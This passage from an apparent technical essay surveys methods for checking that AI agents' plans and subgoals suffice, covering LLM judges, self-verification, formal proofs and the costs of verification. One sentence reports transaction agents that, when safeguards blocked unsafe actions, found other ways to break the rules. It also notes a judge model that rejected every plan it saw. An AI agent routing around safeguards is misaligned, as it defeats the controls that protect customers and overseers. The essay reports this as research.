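VeriMAP did much better than the same kind of system without tests, but only slightly better than GPT-4.1 alone. With the stronger model o3 as planner, its lead over that model on Olympiads was 9.8 percentage points.

The false-approval figures appear to be percentages of all tasks. If so, all of VeriMAP's wrong answers on GSM8K, 6.4% of the tasks, passed every test. On Olympiads, 58.8% of all answers were wrong, and 55.4% were wrong but passed the tests. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the tests caught more than half of the wrong programs but also rejected correct programs in 21.6% of the tasks.

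A wrong answer can pass every test because a test was too loose or because the subtasks were insufficient. Xu and colleagues do not separate these causes, but one of their examples shows a loose test. The problem asks whether some number x is never a solution of an equation, whatever a second number, a, is. Solving for a gives a fraction whose denominator is zero when x is 2 or −2. The general reviewer accepted both numbers. But at −2 the numerator is also zero and the equation holds for every a, so only 2 is correct. VeriMAP's plan passed the first step's result to the third step, where a Python test caught the mistake.

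No part of VeriMAP tests whether the subtasks suffice, and the planner revises its plan only after a subtask fails. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, give an example of what such a system can miss. The question asked for the son of the Italian navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. The planner proposed four steps:

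1. Find the region where Esparza was born.
2. Find the navigator father of the person whose name is associated with that region.
3. Find the explorer of the east coast of "the region" in the result of step 2.
4. Find the navigator whose name is the result of step 3.

The plan passed nine automatic checks of its structure. Step 1 correctly returned Guadalajara, step 2 returned an unrelated man, and step 3 returned James Cook. Each result passed its own checks because it was the right type and appeared in a retrieved text. But step 3 needs a region, and step 2 produces a person. Also, no step identifies the continent or finds anyone's son, so the plan would not answer the question even if every step succeeded.

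Afoud and Wu propose checking that each step produces the type of result the next step needs. This check would stop this plan at step 3 without calling a model, but they have not yet built it. It would not catch a missing step if the remaining steps' types still matched.

Completed subgoals are still some guide to success. In *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026), which trains agents on long web tasks, runs that completed a larger share of their subgoals succeeded more often, with a rank correlation of 0.516 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation doesn't show whether completing every subgoal is enough for success, which would require the success rate among runs that completed them all.

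### Written arguments with recorded evidence

Some requirements are hard to test with a program. *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (Matsakis, 2026) gives the example that every relevant form must display a warning prominently. A coding agent can judge whether a form does this, but no formula defines "prominent". Matsakis therefore has the agent write an evidence file with its rationale and the inputs it used, such as particular functions and tests.

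A program then checks that the file exists and that the recorded inputs are accurate. It does not check the rationale, which is in ordinary language. In Matsakis's tool Habeas Codicem, the agent must include any function or test that someone has labelled as belonging to the requirement. If an input changes, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider its argument.

This method can address sufficiency directly, and Matsakis suggests using it to ask whether a set of tests is enough to show that a requirement holds. For the shop's migration, the evidence file might list the export script, the import script and the website's settings, and contain an argument that together they transfer every record. The checking program would accept the file even though the argument is wrong. It would also miss a new nightly renewal program, because that program is not among the inputs.

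The file gives a reviewer something to examine. Matsakis recommends having other agents reread old arguments even when the inputs have not changed, since a newer model may notice a mistake the first one missed. How much this helps depends on whether reviewers can spot missing facts, because the agent could have left the important one out of both the inputs and the rationale.

### A model's judgment that the steps suffice

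The weakest check, and the easiest to add, is to ask a language model whether the plan would work. This can be very accurate when the text describes everything relevant. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) used problems from PlanBench, a benchmark whose texts describe the initial state, the goal and the effects of each action. GPT-5 correctly classified 99.6% of the plans as valid or invalid, and only about 0.35% of the plans it approved were invalid. The older GPT-4o classified only 80.4% correctly, mostly because it rejected about a third of the valid plans.

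GPT-5 also translated each problem into a formal model for a program to check. This method was less accurate, at 95.9%, and translation errors left 6.9% of cases without a result. For problems like these, a strong model's direct judgment can therefore be more reliable than a formal check of the same model's translation.

An agent's real tasks rarely come with such a complete description. The judge has to infer what the objective requires, and when a plan omits a step, there is no text for the judge to criticize. In *VerifyLLM* (2025), language models' plans for robots lacked 10 to 11 necessary actions on average. Three of the verification methods tested left the score for missing actions unchanged at 10.38, but the verifier had only one billion parameters.

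*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) gives examples of judges both catching and introducing errors. One judge noticed that a plan included slicing the bread but not assembling the sandwich. In a table-setting plan, a judge wrongly removed the step of picking up a second plate because it looked like a repetition.

The best measurements of how models handle omissions come from medicine. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight ways of using a model to judge a clinical note against a transcript of the consultation. They gave the judges pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, so guessing would score the flawed note lower in 50% of pairs. The judges scored it lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

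Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether each one was in the note helped the judges find omissions. The version that did this in a single model call flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the correct ones. Rewording the question, taking votes and automatically optimizing the prompt did not by themselves make the judges useful for finding omissions.

A planner could use the same procedure by listing the conditions the objective requires and naming the subgoal that achieves each one. This would probably work less well than it did for clinical notes, because a transcript contains the facts the note should record. An objective like "move the database without losing anything" leaves out details the planner needs, such as orders that arrive at night.

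Another approach is to train a verifier on plans with known faults. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *GNNVerifier* that fluent descriptions of steps easily mislead model reviewers. They represent a plan as a graph of tools and connections, then create faulty plans by removing steps or replacing tools. The altered plans still fit together, so the verifier cannot detect the faults from mismatched inputs alone. It learns, for example, which tools usually need an intermediate step between them. Using the verifier to correct plans improved the score for complete plans by 16% in relative terms over the best alternative. But the verifier learns from plans treated as correct in the dataset, so it may miss a subgoal that those plans never include.

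The wording of the question given to the judge also matters. The judge in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) decides whether the subgoals "collectively advance" the goal above them. The shop's original three subgoals clearly advance the migration, so they would pass. A judge of sufficiency should instead look for a counterexample.

A plan can pass validation and still perform poorly. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), a search-based planner outperformed language-model planning by 9.8 percentage points on tasks where all the model's plans were valid. On tasks where later steps depended on earlier changes, much of the gap came from valid plans with unnecessary or misordered steps.

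### The same model as planner and judge

A model that reviews its own plan is likely to miss the same errors it missed when writing it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 37 models on nine benchmarks. The verifier's gain is the accuracy of the answers it approves minus the accuracy of all the answers. For example, if a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 80% of the approved answers are correct, the gain is 20 percentage points.

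Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a verifier in a different model family. The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it approved wrong answers from itself or its own family. This may be partly because some models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

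These results come from question answering and may not transfer to planning. In the two-agent missions described earlier, for instance, choosing the second model from another company had no significant extra benefit.

Afoud and Wu tested a judge that had to decide whether the steps of a plan, if they all succeeded, would be sufficient to answer the question. The planner and the judge were the same small model, with eight billion parameters. The judge rejected all five plans it was given, typically because the plan did not guarantee that two things were the same. Rewriting a plan could not satisfy this objection, since no plan can guarantee what a search will return. An entailment check would have allowed the planner to state the missing link as an assumption.

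The rejections did no harm, because the system then tried to answer the question without a plan. Across the study, 12 of 15 runs without a plan were correct, compared with one of 12 runs that carried out a plan. But a judge that rejects every plan does not separate good plans from bad ones, and the study used only five questions.

Judging a single step is easier, but still unreliable when the same model predicts the result and judges it. In *As Expected?* (2026), a model predicts the result of each action and then decides whether the observed result matches. Its decisions agreed with human labels in 87% of the easy cases and 65% of the hard ones, where it had to work out how objects had changed. The results do not show whether a different model would have judged better.

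### Two earlier attempts from 2024

Before current agents, researchers tried to link goals and subgoals with textual entailment classifiers. Such a classifier takes two sentences and labels the second as following from the first, contradicting it or neither. Soukour, Aboucaya and Georgantas (2024) used one in *Leveraging Knowledge Graphs for Goal Model Generation* to suggest subgoals for KAOS models. Their tool searches a collection of facts for ones related to a goal and keeps those that the classifier labels as entailing the goal. If no single fact is enough, the tool adds neighbouring facts and tries again.

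They demonstrated the tool on a flood management system, using 54 facts they had collected themselves. Starting from the goal of anticipating the impact of floods on people, the tool suggested 19 facts, 14 of which helped to refine a goal.

The classifier tests each suggested subgoal separately, so despite its name it does not check whether the decomposition entails the goal. The researchers use the result only as a sign that a subgoal contributes to the goal. If the goal followed from one subgoal, the others would be unnecessary. The tool can also accept a suggestion that partly restates the goal. One goal was to use the flood warning system to predict floods from weather forecasts. A fact about forecasts failed the test alone but passed once the tool added that the flood warning system predicts floods, which was already part of the goal.

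In *Language models are robotic planners*, Sharfuddin and Breaux (2024) had language models write goal refinement graphs for a simulated household robot. The prompt was C++ code that defined the robot's possible actions and gave one example of a goal split into subgoals. The model had to complete the code for a new goal, and a program turned the subgoals into steps.

On 20 tasks, such as turning on a lamp or opening a window, the overlap with human-written programs was 94.2% for GPT-4 and 89.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers say these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier best of 34%, which was measured on the full set of tasks. Overlap is also a poor measure of whether a plan is sufficient. GPT-4's plan for raising the blinds overlapped by 61% but lacked both steps for pulling them.

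The example in the prompt has the KAOS label "complete refinement", but the label is only text that the model can copy, and no part of the system checks it.

### Whether asking for an argument improves the plan

An agent could benefit from writing a satisfaction argument even if nobody checks it. Matsakis says, without giving data, that agents generally meet a requirement better when they have to explain in an evidence file how they met it. Xu and colleagues cite the competition problem about x and a to suggest that writing tests improved VeriMAP's plans. Their benchmark results cannot confirm this, because VeriMAP also used the tests to reject results and trigger new plans.

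The closest experimental evidence comes from *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark that runs language models' cooking plans in a symbolic model of the world. It tests for hidden failures, in which a step goes wrong without stopping the plan. Asking the models to reason explicitly about how each step changes the state substantially reduced these failures. A satisfaction argument requires some of the same reasoning, but it must also connect the final state to the objective.

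The results from Fox and colleagues suggest that the form of the request matters. Asking "Are these subgoals sufficient?" may do little, but asking the model to list each required condition and the subgoal that achieves it gives it something specific to look for. The list can still omit a condition, and a fluent argument for a bad plan might make a reviewer more willing to approve it.

A direct test would compare the same planner under three conditions: writing only a plan, writing a plan with a satisfaction argument, and writing a plan after an equal amount of free reasoning. The third condition is necessary because extra reasoning alone could improve the plan. Researchers would then have to test each plan against requirements the planner had not seen, and separately count the plans that failed because of a missing subgoal.

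## The cost of formalization and when it pays

An entailment check costs money even if the plan is sound, because someone has to write the formulas, review them and investigate any counterexamples. Before language models, most projects that used KAOS avoided formal analysis altogether. AI has since made proofs much cheaper, but people still have to decide what to prove.

### What KAOS projects cost

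In 2004, van Lamsweerde reviewed about 20 industrial KAOS projects at CEDITI, a spin-off from his university. The projects ranged from a newspaper's back office to a hospital's emergency service. A medium-sized project took 3 to 8 person-months, with one or two consultants working for two to five months. Building the models took a third of that effort, about 1 to 2.6 person-months. In a sample of seven projects, the models contained 56 to 640 goals.

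Most of the projects used no formal analysis. CEDITI had only recently added formal tools to its software and was trying them on a few mission-critical projects. Even so, the consultants found the refinement patterns very helpful for finding missing goals. An engineer who knows the pattern for the train example doesn't need a proof to ask whether the train waits for the signal. Looking for obstacles also uncovered missing requirements in many projects that were not mission-critical.

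Van Lamsweerde therefore recommended using diagrams and text by default, with formal specifications "only when and where needed" for critical parts of a model. He based this advice on experience with his own method, without a comparison group, and acknowledged that the benefits of requirements engineering are hard to measure.

Proving software correct took far more work. Tolmach and Klaus note that experts spent years on the specification of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Smaller proofs were also slow. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that every transaction a payment system accepts can pay its fees. It took four person-weeks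 in July 2025, when coding agents were much less capable.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs and watch for crashes. They turned each test's expected result into a formal property of the compiled program. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) summarizes the property as a normal exit, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them.

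Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs in total (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the library libexpat. Some targets remained unproved, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications.

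The work took a few weeks, but the study has 15 authors, so it could still have required a lot of expert time. If all 15 had worked full time for four weeks, that would be 60 person-weeks, or about two and a half working days per library.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of agents produced about six billion output tokens in just under two weeks. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that that many tokens would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model, although Anthropic used an internal one. The mathematician leading the human effort to formalize the same theorem had received £1 million for five years.

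The library proofs cover only single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. They don't cover faulty hardware or dynamic linking, in which a program loads shared code when it runs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's caveat that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". Leip's team has since proved a security property of a complete program on x86, but only for one specific processor and on the assumption that nothing outside the program interferes with it.

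The proofs also don't show that the libraries do what their users want. A library that returned the wrong answer without crashing or failing an assertion would satisfy the property.

### Deciding what to prove

Kleppmann (2025) predicted this fall in costs and argued in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. The proof checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model tries again. But no program can reject a formula for differing from what someone meant.

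For the 123 libraries, much of this work was already done. Programmers had written the fuzz tests, and it is easy to agree that a library shouldn't crash. An agent that has to cut software spending without disrupting anyone's work has no such tests to start from.

Even experts face many choices before they can prove anything. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Engineers have to decide whether they care about memory errors, the order of items or the queue getting stuck. They also have to choose their assumptions, such as whether the computer can run out of memory.

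A model can make these choices badly without anyone noticing. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent, it essentially reproduced the appendix of the paper that introduced the general method. The description passed every check but reflected little of Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the software. An agent could likewise describe how databases usually work instead of how the shop's database works.

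Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that Claude could write proofs with little human involvement, but that writing the definitions the theorems relied on was harder. The formal statements were significantly easier to review when placed beside their English versions.

Other teams divide the work in the same way. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents write and repair the proofs, but a person must approve every change to a specification before the agents apply it to other proofs. Rocq checks the longest proof, so nobody has to read all 183,268 lines of it.

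Leip points out that some of the remaining work is shared. Many programs can use the same proof checker and processor model, but each program needs its own statement of what to prove. Similarly, an agent could reuse a description of a database system in every migration, but each customer's objective would still need its own formula.

### The costs that remain for an agent

A language model can write the formulas in seconds, so most of the time goes to people reviewing them. An agent could save time by requesting review only for new or unclear concepts, as Turing Agent does for intermediate statements. Descriptions of how tools and other components behave may also need testing and adjustment, as C-BASE's contracts did.

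Solvers usually check small plans quickly, but the time they need can grow rapidly with the size of the plan. Thirty yes-or-no facts have about a billion possible combinations. Solvers can rule out most of these without examining them one by one, but they don't always finish. When they don't, the agent has spent time on the search and still needs another way to decide.

Proof attempts can be expensive and still fail. Fiducia, a programming-language project, reports that Claude left five lemmas of a Rocq proof unproved after four days, more than 3,000 rounds of compiling and fixing, and about $3,000 in fees. An agent should therefore set a spending limit before it starts a proof.

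The check can also raise false alarms, rejecting a good plan because a domain property is missing, the objective's formula is too strong, or the solver runs out of time. Someone then has to investigate, and the agent may abandon the good plan for a worse one.

Correctly rejecting a plan doesn't guarantee success, because the agent still has to find a better one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers. The safeguards blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than one task in 20 both correctly and safely, because they found other ways to break the rules.

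Finally, the agent has to repeat part of the check whenever its plan changes. If it revises a plan 20 times and each check uses $2 of computing, the checks cost $40. If a person also spends half an hour on each revision at $60 an hour, the total rises to $640. Dividing the plan into a tree helps, since a change to one subgoal's decomposition leaves the other entailments intact. But a change to a domain property can affect every part of the tree that relies on it.

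### When checking pays

A check is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

p · c · L > K + (1 − p) · f · A

- p is the chance that the plan is insufficient.
- c is the share of insufficient plans that the check catches and the agent then repairs.
- L is the loss avoided each time this happens.
- K is the cost of the check, including people's time.
- f is the chance that the check rejects a sufficient plan.
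- A is the cost of such a false alarm.

The table uses invented figures to apply the rule to two tasks. In the first, an agent sorts copies of a family's photos, so it can start again if something goes wrong. In the second, an agent moves the shop's orders to a new database, and the hosting company deletes the old one as soon as the shop switches over.

| | Sorting photos | Moving orders |
|---|---|---|
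| Chance of an insufficient plan (p) | 10% | 5% |
| Share caught and repaired (c) | 50% | 50% |
| Loss avoided (L) | $5 | $100,000 |
| Cost of the check (K) | $0.10 | $850 |
| Chance of a false alarm (f) | 30% | 30% |
| Cost of a false alarm (A) | $2 | $400 |
| Expected benefit | $0.25 | $2,500 |
| Expected cost | $0.64 | $964 |

Checking the photo plan would lose money even if the check were free, because false alarms would cost $0.54 on average, more than the check would save. Checking the migration plan saves money as long as the chance that the plan is insufficient is above about 1.9%.

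The result depends heavily on whether the shop can undo the damage. If it could restore the lost orders from a backup for $1,500, the expected benefit would fall to $37.50, and the check would no longer be worthwhile. Making an action reversible may therefore be a better investment than proving the plan will work.

Running cheaper checks first also reduces the benefit of the entailment check. Suppose a quick review by a language model has already removed two-fifths of the insufficient migration plans, leaving about a 3% chance that a remaining plan is insufficient. If the faults the review missed are also harder to find, and the entailment check catches only a quarter of them, its expected benefit is about $765, which is less than its cost.

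Sharing the work of formalization lowers the cost per user. If a check costs $850, and $700 of that pays for a description of the database system that 100 shops can share, the cost falls to $157 per shop. The best tasks to formalize are therefore those that many users repeat in a similar form and that can cause expensive, permanent damage.

In practice, p and c are the hardest figures to estimate. No study has measured how often agents' own subgoals are insufficient. The share caught depends on the quality of the formulas and assumptions. If bad formulas hide the gap in one-fifth of insufficient plans, and false domain properties hide it in one-fifth of the rest, the check can catch at most 64% of them. *Please measure verification burden* urges researchers to publish how many tokens or how much money it takes to build and verify their systems. Without such figures, users can't tell whether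 a check fits their budget.

The rule also leaves out the risk of false confidence. If the shop skips its backup because the plan has a proof, the check could increase the expected loss.

### Why not test the outcome?

If the agent can write its objective as a formula, a program can often test whether the formula is true once the work is done. After the migration, for example, it can compare the two databases. Such a test doesn't require a formal plan or a list of domain properties, and it catches faults that an entailment check can't, such as a failed import or a nightly program that adds orders. For the photos and much other reversible work, testing the outcome is the better choice.

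Tests are also easier to trust. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that a test can reveal a fault and produce a bug report that anyone can examine. A proof covers every case but relies on definitions and models that are hard to check. This argument applies mainly to plans that pass an entailment check. When a plan fails, the solver's counterexample is as concrete as a bug report, and the manager can see at once that a late order would be lost.

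Testing can also find faults that a proof doesn't cover. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression program zlib. In 105 million runs, fuzzing found no memory errors in the application code but exposed two other bugs (quoted in jmason.ie, 2026). One made it possible to disable the program, which the specification didn't rule out, and the other was a memory error in the Lean software the program ran on.

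But a test of the outcome comes too late if the agent can't undo its work. Once the hosting company has deleted the old database, the shop can no longer recover the missing orders or even compare the two databases. Rehearsing on a copy can reveal some faults, such as a broken import script, but it wouldn't reveal the late orders, because customers don't place orders in the copy.

Some outcomes take too long to observe. A manager who cuts software spending in October may not discover until March that the accountant needed the tax program. Other outcomes can't be observed at all, such as whether someone kept a secret copy of a customer list. An entailment check can reject a plan that leaves such a possibility open, but a plan that passes can still fail if the check's assumptions are wrong.

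An objective may also cover more cases than anyone could test. The fuzz tests of the 123 libraries tried only a sample of the possible inputs, whereas the proofs cover every input under 64 MB. The errors Claude found show that this difference matters in practice. It matters less for an agent that must produce one particular spreadsheet, because a program can inspect the result directly.

Delegation is another reason to check the plan first. In the example of the overloaded payment service, a test at the end of the hour would come after the submitting agent had done exactly what it was told. An entailment check could have exposed the gap in the agent's instructions before it acted. This matters more if the work goes to an outside contractor, who may expect payment for meeting the agreed specification.

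A checked decomposition also makes it easier to find out why a test of the outcome failed. If the entailments hold and the domain properties and expectations are true, a goal that fails must have at least one subgoal that also fails. In the earlier tree, with four levels of decomposition and three subgoals at each split, the agent can test the objective's three subgoals, choose one that failed, test the three below it, and continue down to a leaf. It reaches a faulty leaf goal after at most 12 tests, if it can test the goals at every level.

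If a goal fails even though all the subgoals in its entailment-checked decomposition succeeded, the cause is probably a false domain property or expectation. The agent can look for it among the premises of that one decomposition. Without an entailment check, the decomposition could also lack a subgoal, and the agent would have to work out what was missing after the goal had failed.
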